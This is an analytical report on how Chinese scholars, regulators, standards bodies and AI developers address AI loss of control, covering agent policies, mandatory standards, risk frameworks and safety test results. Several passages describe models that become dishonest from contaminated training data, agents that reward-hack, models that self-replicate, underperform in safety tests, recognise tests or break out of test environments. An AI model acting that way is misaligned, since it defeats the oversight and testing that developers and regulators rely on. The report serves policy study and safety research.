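Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, who teach international and public affairs at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, think this kind of comparison does harm. Their paper *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025), published in a Peking University journal, argues against the idea that governments should control AI as they control nuclear technology. They find this idea in the views of Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the *Science* paper, in Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's proposals for AI arms control, and in UN Secretary-General António Guterres's July 2023 call for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

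They rely on three differences between the technologies:

1. Nuclear weapons need scarce materials and large plants that inspectors can watch. AI spreads through open source, and much of its value comes from wide use in ways nobody planned.
2. A nuclear regulator knows what the danger is, even if it does not know who is hiding a bomb programme. With AI, regulators and developers share a "common ignorance" (共同无知) of what the risks are and where they will appear.
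3. Two superpowers led the control of nuclear weapons through treaties. AI already has many overlapping rules and bodies, which differ from one government to another.

Su and Jia conclude that nuclear-style controls would slow useful innovation and still miss the real dangers. They also worry that the nuclear comparison turns AI into a matter of national security, which favours secrecy over open source, and encourages people to see US–China competition as a new Cold War. They accuse American hawks of promoting the Cold War comparison to win support for a hard line on China. Chinese state newspapers made a similar accusation a year later about American calls to slow down.

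They advise calming the public. Citing earlier research, they argue that people learned to fear AI from experts, not from any real disaster. They suggest gentler comparisons, such as the internet, electricity or food safety regulation. They also want experts to separate short-term from long-term risks, so that "superintelligence" and doomsday scenarios do not distract from more realistic present problems.

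This is a good argument against copying the atomic energy agency, because inspectors can count centrifuges but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. It is a much weaker argument against worrying about loss of control. Su and Jia never claim that an AI system could not escape, and if regulators and developers are both ignorant of the risks, they cannot rule this one out. The ease of copying would also make an escaped model harder to contain than a stolen warhead. Su and Jia could fairly write in 2025 that AI had not had its Cuban missile crisis. The 2026 framework describes models breaking out of tests and into real systems. Those incidents are far smaller than that crisis, but they mean the case for concern no longer rests only on what experts fear.

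### Present harms first

Other Chinese specialists give loss of control less attention than other AI risks. At a seminar on frontier AI risks in Beijing on 15 July 2026, speakers stressed misuse, cyberattacks, data leaks and disinformation, according to Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI global governance*. Wang Wei, chief operating officer of the social media company Weibo, said AI risks had gone beyond inaccurate and biased content, but the further harms he named, to users' judgement, social trust and the order of public opinion, are still effects of content. Pan Jianfeng of the security company 360 reported that his team had found 23 vulnerabilities in the AI agent OpenClaw and ten related products.

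Each man described the risk his company deals with every day, which is a reason to believe them about those risks but not to draw conclusions about others. Nobody in the newspaper's account argued that loss of control was unreal. Pan's findings are relevant to it, because a security hole that lets a criminal into an agent's host computer might also give the agent access that nobody intended.

Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told reporters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised", Outlook India reports. His organisation works on cooperation between the two sides, so he has some reason to stress agreement. The Chinese writers cited here mostly support his view, but the differences in framing and priorities matter more than the agreement. Yao and Su could agree on the same list of risks and still give opposite advice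 on whether to spend next year's budget on shutdown tests or on preventing fraud.

### What surveys and paper counts measure

These are the opinions of about a dozen people who chose to write or whom an editor chose to quote. A survey could show how common each view is, but its result would depend heavily on the wording because *shikong* has several senses. An engineer who tells a pollster that AI *shikong* is a serious worry may be thinking of a warehouse robot going out of control. Researchers could get clearer answers by avoiding the word and asking how likely a model is to copy itself or disable its own shutdown, and by what date. They should also ask respondents to rank this danger against others, because most people will call almost any risk "important" if they give up nothing by saying so. For the same reason, they should separate the answers of people who train large models from those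 of people who only use them.

Counts of research papers have a similar problem with *anquan*. A search for AI and *anquan* would return, for example, three Chinese journal articles from 2025: Weng's, Su and Jia's, and Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan's *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践*. The third comes from a university school of Marxism and sets out China's "scientific" plan for AI governance under the headings of common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security. TC260 uses the same four adjectives, in the same order, to open its 2026 section on principles. One of the three articles proposes safeguards against loss of control, one warns against exaggerating such dangers and one restates official policy. None reports an experiment. A rising count of such articles would show that writing about *anquan* is good for academic careers. Counting technical papers on deception, shutdown or alignment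 would come closer to measuring how much work China does on the problem.

### Whether the debate reaches policy

Geopolitechs wrote in September 2025 that academics were still debating AI governance intensely, but that the government had become more cautious and many of the discussions "seem to have limited influence on actual policymaking". As evidence, it said the CAC had not hurried to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI. It also expected the World AI Cooperation Organization to displace CnAISDA, the network China had recently announced as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

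The claim is an impression, and rule-making has sped up since then, with the May 2026 policy on agents and work on a mandatory standard. The same article also describes the framework as a consensus built from contributions across China's AI community. Both statements can be true if experts have more say over a voluntary document than over binding law. Sheehan and Singer treat the 2025 framework as a statement of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. On that view, the framework is already expert opinion in official form, so praise from the same circle of experts adds no independent support.

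The two groups overlap. The framework's acknowledgements name universities and laboratories, and standards officials appear in academic projects. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues' *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (2026), a Fudan University report on the risks of superintelligence, lists Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute among its expert advisers, alongside philosophers and other academics. Ideas about superintelligence could reach a standard through advisers like him, but his listing is not evidence that they have.

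Comparing what experts asked for with what TC260 later wrote does not settle whether the experts influenced it. The *Science* paper came out less than four months before the first framework listed loss of control, but drafting was probably under way by then. Su and Jia asked for less talk of doomsday, but the 2025 version, released a few months later, contained more of it. They also wrote approvingly of graded risks, regulatory sandboxes and "agile governance", all of which the 2026 version includes. However, regulators in several countries were already using those ideas, and the Chinese government had its own reasons to favor them.

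Research funding doesn't show which view officials hold either. The National Social Science Fund, which distributes state money, supported Weng's article through a major project on national security law and Su and Jia's through a grant for young scholars. The state paid for both the warning about an AI Chernobyl and the argument that such comparisons mislead. Expert writing can show which ideas are respectable in China and available to drafters, and AI escaping human control is clearly one of them. But it can't show which ideas an official would defend against a ministry that wants faster deployment, because officials who write binding rules have to make that choice and these writers did not.

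## Which Chinese laws and standards address loss of control

China addresses loss of control mostly in voluntary documents. As of late November 2026, no Chinese rule in force appears to require developers to test whether a model deceives its evaluators, copies itself or resists shutdown. The closest is a May 2026 policy on AI agents, which names loss of control as a risk but has no penalties. A mandatory standard for agents is due by the end of 2027.

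### Rules for chatbots and other public services

China's main AI rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, don't mention loss of control. The CAC and six other bodies issued them in July 2023. Providers must stop illegal content when they find it, retrain the model and report the matter. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, Article 17 also requires a security assessment and the filing of its algorithm with the authorities.

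The most important provision for loss of control is Article 2, which exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The exemption makes sense for content, because an offensive answer that nobody outside the laboratory reads does little harm, but it makes less sense for a model that can act. A developer whose unreleased model tried to copy itself to an outside server would not have broken the measures.

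TC260's security requirements of February 2024 explain how to carry out the assessment. They name long-term risks, such as self-replication, but set no test for them. For content, the document lists 31 risks under five headings, starting with violations of "core socialist values". A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable.

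The national standard that followed, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025. It keeps the question banks and the 31 risks, which don't include loss of control. Question banks can reasonably test whether a chatbot will repeat forbidden claims, but they show little about how an agent would act when given access to a system and a deadline.

The labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, deal only with content risks such as fake videos, not with whether people can stop an AI system. Providers must put visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and hidden labels in the file data. The mandatory standard GB 45438 sets out how to do this.

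The measures on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, address AI's influence on its users. The CAC's draft of December 2025 would have required providers to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to let them leave a conversation easily. It would also have required staff to take over if a user talked about suicide. The user's distress would have triggered this human intervention even if the system was working properly.

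### Laws that reach beyond public services

The amended Cybersecurity Law has covered AI since 1 January 2026. Its new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. The article doesn't mention loss of control, and companies can't breach it because it assigns all of these tasks to the state. Its main value is that it provides a basis in national law for more specific rules later.

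Older cybersecurity duties could matter more in an emergency. Since November 2025, network operators in China have had to report serious incidents to the authorities, within one hour for critical infrastructure and four hours for most others. The duty depends on the damage, so if a runaway agent shut down a hospital's network, the hospital would probably have to report it, but the agent's developer might not. Nobody would have to report a breakout that did no damage, although regulators could learn a lot from one.

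Ethics review is the only area where binding rules cover laboratory research. China's general measures on science and technology ethics, in force since December 2023, require outside experts to check the ethics committee's review of certain research, including work on highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that pose risks to safety or health. Trial measures for AI followed, and *清风物语* (2026), a newsletter from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics, carried them in spring 2026. These rules could make developers think about human control before a product exists, but the organisation's own committee, or one it hires, does the first review. An ethics committee is also better at judging a research plan than at finding out whether a finished model hides its abilities.

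### The May 2026 policy on agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the industry ministry and the economic planner (the National Development and Reform Commission) published a joint policy on AI agents. Its English title is *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presented the policy as part of the "AI Plus" campaign, which aims for more than 70% adoption of agents and new smart devices by 2027.

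The policy mainly promotes the use of AI agents. In the English translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, 19 of the policy's 38 items describe applications, such as dispatching electricity and reviewing evidence in court. Ten cover safety and governance, and the rest cover technology, standards and industry.

Lawyers nicknamed the document the "new agent rules", but *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理*, a legal commentary on the Mondaq website, describes it as a policy document. The policy document has no penalties and no effective date. Its closing section assigns the work to the three issuing bodies and "relevant authorities", so officials will have to account for progress. A company can't breach it, but one that ignores it may struggle when binding rules arrive.

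#### Where loss of control appears

Item 8 of the policy lists "loss of operational control" among the risks that better security technology should prevent, along with data poisoning, privacy leaks, tampering with algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Since the other risks are all attacks or technical faults, the phrase most naturally means that an agent stops working properly, which is the plainest sense of *shikong*.

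In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), from the same day, an official used a slightly different phrase, "behavioural loss of control" (行为失控), listing it with privacy leaks and unauthorised operations. The official attributed these risks to agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions. That explanation comes closer to describing an AI system acting against people's wishes, because a system with little autonomy could still crash but could hardly overstep its authority. Neither text specifies whether the agent would still obey a stop command.

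#### Detecting, intervening, blocking and recovering

Item 2 calls for better abilities to detect (发现), intervene in (干预), block (阻断) and recover from (恢复) "non-compliant agent behaviour". For example, if a company's agent starts deleting customer records that it was only meant to sort, monitoring software has to detect the deletions, and someone has to pause the task or correct the instructions. If that fails, the company has to cut off the agent's access to the database and then restore the records from a backup.

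These four steps would help against any misbehaving agent, whatever the cause. They are not duties on companies, though press summaries can give that impression. In the bilingual text from Sinocism, a newsletter on China, they come under the heading of improving toolchains, the software engineers use to build and run agents. The sentence calls for developing safety tools, such as programs that spot abnormal behaviour, but doesn't require anyone to install them.

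The word "non-compliant" (非合规) also leaves a gap. An agent that deletes records without permission is clearly non-compliant, but a model that deliberately underperforms in a safety test may not be, because no rule requires a model to do its best. Monitoring that checks agents against a list of rules could miss such underperformance.

Item 10 comes closer to describing a working system. It calls for regular risk identification, early warning and intervention, with people and machines jointly reviewing, intercepting and blocking agents' actions. The rest of the item is about misuse, including automated attacks, fraud and false information. The document again treats an agent that goes wrong and a person who uses one to do harm as a single problem.

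#### The user's final decision

The most developed passage on human control is item 6, which calls for a clear line between three kinds of decision:

1. Some decisions belong only to the user.
2. Others the agent may take once the user has authorised them.
3. The agent may take the rest by itself.

Agents must not go beyond what the user has authorised. Users keep the right to know about the decisions an agent makes by itself, and the final say over them. The 2025 framework was less precise and did not specify whether the user, the company or the state should have the final say.

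A user's final say is useful only while the decision can be reversed. A user can cancel a restaurant booking that an agent made by itself, but can't take back an email that a customer has already read. The policy doesn't call for companies to keep irreversible actions out of the third group, which would be the obvious safeguard. The final say also depends on the agent giving the user an honest account of what it did. If the same fault appeared in a million copies of an agent, the developer would need the power to stop them all, whatever each user preferred.

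Item 7 suggests exploring the use of blockchain, a form of record-keeping in which many computers hold matching copies, to make agents' behaviour traceable in important settings. An agent would have trouble altering such a record to hide its actions. The proposal is one of the few Chinese measures that would work against a system that conceals what it has done, provided the agent couldn't also control what went into the record. Ordinary logs on a separate computer might do the job more cheaply.

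#### Which agents would face official checks

Item 11 divides agents by where people use them and how much harm they could do. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the sector's regulator will decide which uses to allow and will apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, companies will assess themselves, report information, and rely on platform rules and industry self-regulation.

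Recall is the strongest power in the policy because it could take a faulty agent out of use everywhere. But the policy doesn't create this power. Officials are to use it "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", and most of those laws and standards have not been issued yet.

Dividing systems by use has the same weakness as the framework's risk grades, and it also leaves out a system's level of intelligence. An office assistant built on a model that is very good at hacking could end up in the lighter category, although its potential impact would be large if it went wrong. An official might put it in the stricter category because of its "potential impact", but the text gives office work as an example of low risk.

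Geopolitechs offers an explanation for this emphasis. It reports that many Chinese experts think runaway-agent scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions, while in practice people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and access, or shut it down. This is a good answer to the idea that any agent with a bank account could take over an economy. However, it assumes that the limits hold, and four months after the policy, TC260 itself published an account of models that broke out of their test environments.

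### The mandatory standard for agent safety

The standards administration opened work on a mandatory standard for agents seven weeks after the policy came out. Its notice of 27 June (国家标准委, 2026) lists 29 mandatory standards for ministries to draft or revise, including ones for hedge trimmers and electric wheelchairs. The agent standard comes first and has the longest schedule, 18 months, so the drafters should finish by late December 2027.

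The CAC is in charge of the agent standard, with TC260 as the technical committee. The drafters are the state-owned telecoms operator China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, and CNCERT/CC. The agent standard is the only one on the list for which the administration ordered an English version, titled "General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application", apparently with foreign readers in mind.

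Xinhua's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026), first published in a telecoms newspaper, describes a planned standard as the world's first mandatory national standard for agent safety. According to the report, agents have extended the risks of AI from what it outputs to what it does by itself. The report names four problems: information leaks, loss of control over permissions (权限失控), misuse of tools, and deviation from intent (意图偏离). Deviation from intent could cover misalignment, where an agent's aims differ from its user's, but it could equally cover an agent that misunderstood a vague request or one that a criminal had hijacked.

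The drafters aim for requirements that companies can implement and laboratories can test, and the standard is meant to give regulators a legal basis for supervision and market access. A test for deviation from intent would be the first Chinese rule under which an agent could fail because of its own aims. A test for excessive permissions is more likely, because inspectors can compare a list of permissions with a job description, while intent is hard to measure.

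The standard's scope is a clearer limitation. It covers agent products and services for the public, so it would leave out agents that a developer uses only inside its own laboratory. Those agents may be more dangerous, since developers test their most capable models internally before giving anyone else access.

TC260's working group on AI safety discussed the agent standard at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory on 18 July, according to *六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026), a post on the Chinese portal Sina. The group also voted on whether to seek public comment on six guidance documents, which cover AI in broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government. No public draft of the agent standard seems to have appeared since.

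### Identity codes, phones and a voluntary pact

China is issuing other agent rules faster, and several would make agents easier to control, though they don't mention loss of control. ET Net, a Hong Kong financial news service, reports in *智能體互聯國家標準發布，小米、快手等企業參與編制* (2026) that the market regulator released seven national standards in June 2026 on how agents connect with one another. The standards cover identity codes, how agents find each other, and how they call tools, among other things. The regulator plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory later.

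ET Net reported that officials issued the first codes, more than 2,000, to agents in important industries at a meeting in Beijing on 21 July. It described the seven standards as guidance documents, which rank below even recommended standards. A unique code would help an investigator identify whose agent had entered a system, and an operator could refuse entry to agents without one. If an agent copied itself without permission, the copy would presumably have no code, unless the original's code was copied too.

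TC260 also issued security guidelines on 1 July for organisations that deploy or use agents based on large models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*. Like the framework, they are guidance.

The industry ministry has more direct power over phones, because manufacturers can't sell a phone in China without a network access permit. In November it published a notice on phones, tablets and wearables with pre-installed agents, summarised in *工信部为智能体终端立规* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site Yesky. During network access testing, the agent must pass a fraud risk assessment and a check that it works properly with the device. App developers must consent before an agent can operate their apps.

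The notice's rules on upgrades are more relevant to loss of control. A company that wants to send an upgraded agent to devices already in use must first give the ministry a plan covering the timing, the number and type of users, the uses and the data safeguards. Afterwards it must submit a report, and it can offer the service formally only after an expert assessment. Trying an upgrade on a limited group first would limit the harm if the new version behaved badly. But as summarised, the rules don't require companies to look for unintended behaviour, and a trial of a few weeks could miss rare behaviour.

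Companies have also made their own promises. In October 2025 the China Software Industry Association published *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent*, a group standard, which is a voluntary standard that associations can issue without state approval. *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026), an article in Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper, 联合早报, reports that 20 organisations, including CAICT, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and Douyin, launched a self-discipline pact on agents on 4 November 2026.

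The pact goes further than the May policy in calling for circuit breakers that trip when an agent behaves abnormally (异常熔断), where the policy mentions only blocking. It also promises users final control over important matters. It attributes behavioural loss of control to technical defects and outside attacks, and training that gives a model the wrong aims would count as a defect only on a generous reading. The report mentions no penalty for members that break the pact.

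### The risk-grading standard and the AI law

The risk-grading standard has made less visible progress, and no finished text seems to be public more than a year after TC260 invited organisations to help draft it. The standard could matter a good deal for loss of control, because a system's grade might eventually determine whether it needs official testing. The May policy, presumably issued while the standard was being drafted, sorts agents by use and impact, which makes it a little more likely that the standard will also leave unreleased models ungraded.

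A general AI law is further away. The State Council included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025. In the summer of 2026, the state planning agency and the foreign ministry promised faster work but gave no draft or date.

Only a law or a State Council regulation is likely to give regulators substantial new powers over developers who haven't released anything. On their own, departmental rules can set only modest penalties, and a standard can't make a company submit to testing before release unless another rule requires it. Without one, the CAC will probably continue to work through products and services, which it already regulates.

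### From framework to standard

Content labelling seems to support Sheehan and Singer's expectation that the framework would lead quickly to binding standards. TC260 released its draft standards plan in January 2025, four months after the first framework, and labelling came first. The government issued the labelling measures and the mandatory standard in March 2025, and both took effect on 1 September, just under a year after the framework.

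The dates also show that work on labelling began before the framework came out. The CAC published the draft labelling rules for comment on 14 September 2024, five days after the framework, so officials must have written them before then. TC260 had already issued a practice guide on labelling AI content in August 2023. The same officials produced the framework and the labelling rules to address the same concerns, and labelling was fast because the regulator already wanted it and had worked out how to do it.

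Agents don't fit a simple sequence either. The standards administration began work on the mandatory standard in June 2026, before the framework's long appendix on agents came out that September. The appendix may be partly a preview of the standard.

Automated driving is another useful comparison because its safety standard is about whether a machine stays under control. China turned a recommended standard from 2024 into a mandatory one in 2026, according to *我国首部 L3/L4 智能网联汽车自动驾驶系统安全要求强制性国标正式发布，2027 年 7 月起实施* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

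| Subject | Earlier voluntary document | Mandatory standard | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI content | Practice guide, August 2023 | Published March 2025 | September 2025 |
| Automated driving | Recommended standard, 2024 | Approved by August 2026 | July 2027 |
| Agents | Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Draft due by the end of 2027 | No date set |

If companies get a similar period to prepare, the agent standard will probably bind them in 2028. That is quick for a mandatory standard on a new technology, but slow compared with the pace of AI development.

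The driving standard also shows how specific Chinese regulators can be about control when they know what to measure. A self-driving car must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver. If the car may hand back control, it must monitor whether the driver is able to take over. When it can't continue safely, it must carry out a manoeuvre that keeps the risk as low as possible. Outside laboratories check these requirements with simulations and tests on tracks and public roads. A standard for agents could borrow the monitoring and manoeuvre requirements, since an agent also needs a person who is able to take over and a safe way to stop. An equivalent of the competent driver would be harder to find because agents do so many different jobs.

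### The enforcement record

There is no sign that a Chinese regulator has ever punished a company for an AI system that acted on its own against the wishes of its developer or user. Published enforcement deals with content and misuse. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI abuse, the CAC reported action against more than 3,500 AI products and the removal of about 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content. Some of the products were agents, but the campaign targeted problems such as tools that undress people in photographs, cloned voices and unregistered services.

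This absence doesn't prove that no such incident has happened, since Chinese regulators don't publish every case and often deal with companies in private meetings. But it is what one would expect from the rules. To punish a developer for a model's deception, a regulator would have to find a provision the developer had broken, and the current rules contain only general ones, such as the duty to keep networks secure.

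Chinese courts have come slightly closer to addressing loss of control. In a judgment reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled against a user who had sued a chatbot's provider. The chatbot had given the user wrong information about a university, then offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information was wrong. The court held that an AI system can't make a binding promise by itself, and that the provider was liable only if it was at fault, which the user had not shown.

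The reasoning about a chatbot's false promise could also apply to AI escaping human control, though the two situations are very different. If a company is liable only when it was careless, a court hearing a case about a runaway agent would have to decide which precautions a careful company takes. Few binding rules currently address that question, and a mandatory standard would give the court a list of precautions. That may be the agent standard's most practical effect on loss of control, provided the list includes a way to stop the agent.

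## What Chinese developers test and publish

No binding Chinese rule clearly requires developers to test for deception or self-replication, so those that do are acting voluntarily. Chinese companies have promised some work of this kind, and a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai tests their models and publishes the results. The companies publish much less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, graded three Chinese developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). By June 2026, none of the three had published a safety framework, which is a company policy that sets out which dangers the company tests for, which results would make it hold a model back, and who decides.

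### The commitments of December 2024

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), seventeen Chinese companies including DeepSeek signed AI safety commitments in December 2024 that were strikingly similar to pledges by developers elsewhere. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* lists Alibaba and Baidu among the signatories.

The sixth commitment comes closest to addressing loss of control. Signatories promise to assess security risks in frontier applications, including "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements", and give agents and embodied intelligence (robots and other machines with bodies) as examples. "Uncontrollable elements" could mean an agent that works around a stop command, but the phrase would also cover a robot with a faulty arm. The commitment covers applications, so on a strict reading it leaves out unreleased models.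 The promise to share the findings with the public is the most useful part, because outsiders can check whether a company has done so.

Chinese developers' follow-up on safety commitments has been limited. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 article in AI Frontiers, noted that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of commitments, though the reason is unclear. Zhipu, the Beijing company now called Z.ai, had joined an international pledge at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, as the UK government announced at the time. Signatories agreed to develop frameworks for managing severe risks. AI Frontiers reported that no Chinese signatory had done so by the time of the article, but also described compliance in the rest of the world as patchy.

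### The Shanghai framework

The most detailed Chinese scheme for deciding when a model is too dangerous comes from outside the companies. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers to use, and they revised it a year later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a companion document that Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote in November 2026, explains how the parent framework works and adapts the revised version to models that anyone can download.

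The parent framework makes loss of control its own category, alongside misuse, accidents and systemic risks. TC260 instead puts rule-breaking by models under inherent risks and escape from human control under derivative risks.

The framework sets two kinds of threshold. Red lines are outcomes that a developer must not accept, and yellow lines are early warnings that call for stronger precautions. There are separate red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. A developer tests a model against them and places it in one of three zones:

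1. In the green zone, the developer can release the model with standard measures.
2. In the yellow zone, the model needs stronger safeguards and someone's authorisation.
3. In the red zone, the developer takes extraordinary measures, such as restricting the model's development as well as its release.

To judge how close a model is to a line, the developer considers where people will use it, what could set off a harm, and which of the model's abilities make that harm possible. The trigger can be a criminal or misalignment in the model itself, so the same method works for both.

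This scheme can handle a model that tries to copy itself during testing, a case that TC260's five grades handle badly. The developer analyses the model before training, before release and after release, and takes its behaviour in the laboratory into account.

The measures for the yellow zone fit loss of control less well. According to Tse and colleagues, they rely on checking who the users are, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where and how customers deploy it. The first two are designed to stop malicious customers, and only the third would do much about a model that misbehaves on its own. None of them covers a model still inside the company. The framework is also not binding, since its authors have no power over the developers it addresses.

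### What the laboratory's tests found

The Shanghai laboratory applies the framework in a series of technical reports. The first, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered seven areas and found no model over a red line. Liu, Yu and colleagues published version 1.5 in February 2026. They updated five of the areas and tested 13 models, including eight Chinese models from Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax, Z.ai, Tencent and Alibaba. They tested no DeepSeek models, which is surprising given how widely people use them.

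Two of the five areas concern misuse. The first is cyber offence. The laboratory gave models "capture the flag" exercises, in which a hacker breaks into a computer to find a hidden piece of text. The models quickly solved exercises of low and medium difficulty, but they failed those that needed long planning and rarely recovered when a first attempt went wrong. The researchers also expanded a set of simulated attacks on realistic systems to 32 environments.

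These cyber results are out of date. The laboratory stopped testing on 31 January 2026, and the Future of Life Institute describes a model from that spring, Anthropic's Mythos, that found thousands of unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks without human guidance. The February report covers a generation of models that no longer leads, so it offers little reassurance about hacking by newer ones.

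The second misuse area is persuasion. The newer reasoning models were much better at changing opinions than earlier ones. The laboratory also trained models to resist manipulation, which cut the shift in their opinions by up to 62% without reducing their general ability. In these tests models persuaded other models, so the figure does not measure how well people could be protected.

The other three areas (deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication) concern how models themselves behave and are the ones that matter for loss of control.

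Liu and colleagues found that a model became dishonest on unrelated subjects when 1–5% of its training data consisted of dishonest or otherwise misaligned examples. Reducing the share of bad examples helped only slightly. Few developers could promise that 99% of their data is clean, so the same fault could enter by accident. The researchers contaminated the data deliberately, though, so their results don't show that models on sale are dishonest.

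In its work on uncontrolled AI research, the laboratory studied agents that build up their own memory and tools as they work. Some learned to game the measure of success instead of doing the task (reward hacking) or to reuse unsafe tools. Reminding the agents to be safe gave only superficial protection. This counts against the idea, left open in TC260's 2026 text, that a model that breaks rules to finish a task only needs better instructions. More reassuringly, agents that talked to each other on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to become less safe by doing so.

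On self-replication, the 2025 report placed most models in the green zone and certain reasoning models in the yellow.

The results on conduct are less conclusive than those on misuse. When a model fails to hack a server, researchers can be fairly sure that it lacked the skill, or at least that they failed to elicit it. But a model that behaves honestly in a test may be doing so because it recognised the test. Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly tell test settings apart from real use.

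### Concordia AI's monitor

Concordia AI's monitoring platform tracks the same risks over time in models from 15 leading developers worldwide, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. Its first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Three of the platform's four domains (cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical risks) mainly concern misuse, and the fourth is loss of control. The risk index for loss of control rose 50% over the previous year, compared with 17–38% for the other three.

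A percentage rise depends on where it starts, so this doesn't show that loss of control had become the greatest of the four dangers. Such an index can also rise because models become more capable, their safeguards get worse, or both. Later editions help distinguish these causes. Concordia AI titled its announcement of the first-quarter 2026 report "Misuse Safeguards Improve while Loss-of-control Safety Stagnates". In July it launched a second version of the platform, and in its August update it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

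A developer can train a model to refuse questions about nerve gas and check the result the same afternoon, but nobody has a comparably simple method for teaching a model not to deceive its testers. Chinese developers also have practice with refusals, since regulators already test whether chatbots refuse forbidden topics.

Concordia AI has some ties to the work it monitors. It helped write the framework behind the Shanghai tests, and it wrote the companion document with Z.ai, one of the companies whose products it can judge. These ties are a reason to want a second monitor, though Concordia's finding that safety has stagnated is unflattering to developers.

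A state body may provide a benchmark. In February 2026 CAICT, the government telecoms research institute, released a second version of its AI Safety Benchmark. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #26* calls it the most thorough overhaul yet, with much more attention to frontier risks. Officials can more easily adopt a benchmark from a ministry's own institute than one from a social enterprise.

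### What the six largest names have published

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counted twelve developers with a published framework in December 2025, none of them Chinese. Six months later the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. It did not assess Moonshot, Tencent or ByteDance.

| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Models in the Shanghai tests, February 2026 | Other signs of safety work |
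|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | D- | GLM-4.7 | Wrote the open-weight framework with Concordia AI; released GLM-5.3 in stages |
| Alibaba | D- | Two Qwen3 models | Discloses more than its peers about its models' misaligned tendencies |
| DeepSeek | F | None | Work against reward hacking by agents |
| Moonshot | Not graded | Kimi K2 | Limits on cyber offence in Kimi |
| Tencent | Not graded | Hunyuan-A13B | Joined the November 2026 pact on agents |
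| ByteDance | Not graded | Seed-OSS and Doubao Seed 1.8 | New safety department |

The items on DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance come from October 2026 issues of Concordia AI's newsletter, so they are later than the grades. DeepSeek's is the most relevant to loss of control, because reward hacking is an early and measurable form of misalignment. Moonshot's limits address misuse. ByteDance's new department could work on anything from fraud to runaway agents.

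Z.ai is the hardest to classify. Its name is now on a document called a risk management framework, but the document gives recommendations to developers in general and does not commit Z.ai to run a particular test or to stop at a particular result. Counting it as a company safety framework would overstate Z.ai's commitments.

Having a framework would not guarantee strong safeguards either. The December 2025 assessment found measures against loss of control very underdeveloped across the twelve policies it scored. The lack of a published Chinese framework still matters, because outsiders cannot criticise thresholds they have not seen.

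### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, organised it under 37 indicators in six domains, and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew. The institute averaged the grades for each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

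No company scored higher than a C+. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Z.ai scored 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87 and DeepSeek 0.47. Z.ai and DeepSeek had both received a D in the previous edition, while Alibaba's grade stayed at D-.

All three Chinese companies received an F in the existential safety domain, which covers plans for controlling very capable AI and for monitoring models that a company uses internally. They also received an F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities such as autonomous replication. They did best on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C-. These grades are roughly what one would expect, since Chinese regulation stresses content.

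The reviewers also thought that all three companies' ratings largely reflected the Chinese regulatory environment rather than the companies' own safety leadership, and they described leaving the problem to the government as "complete passivity". They gave Z.ai some credit for its ability to respond to incidents and its precautions around internal use, and Alibaba some for its openness about misalignment.

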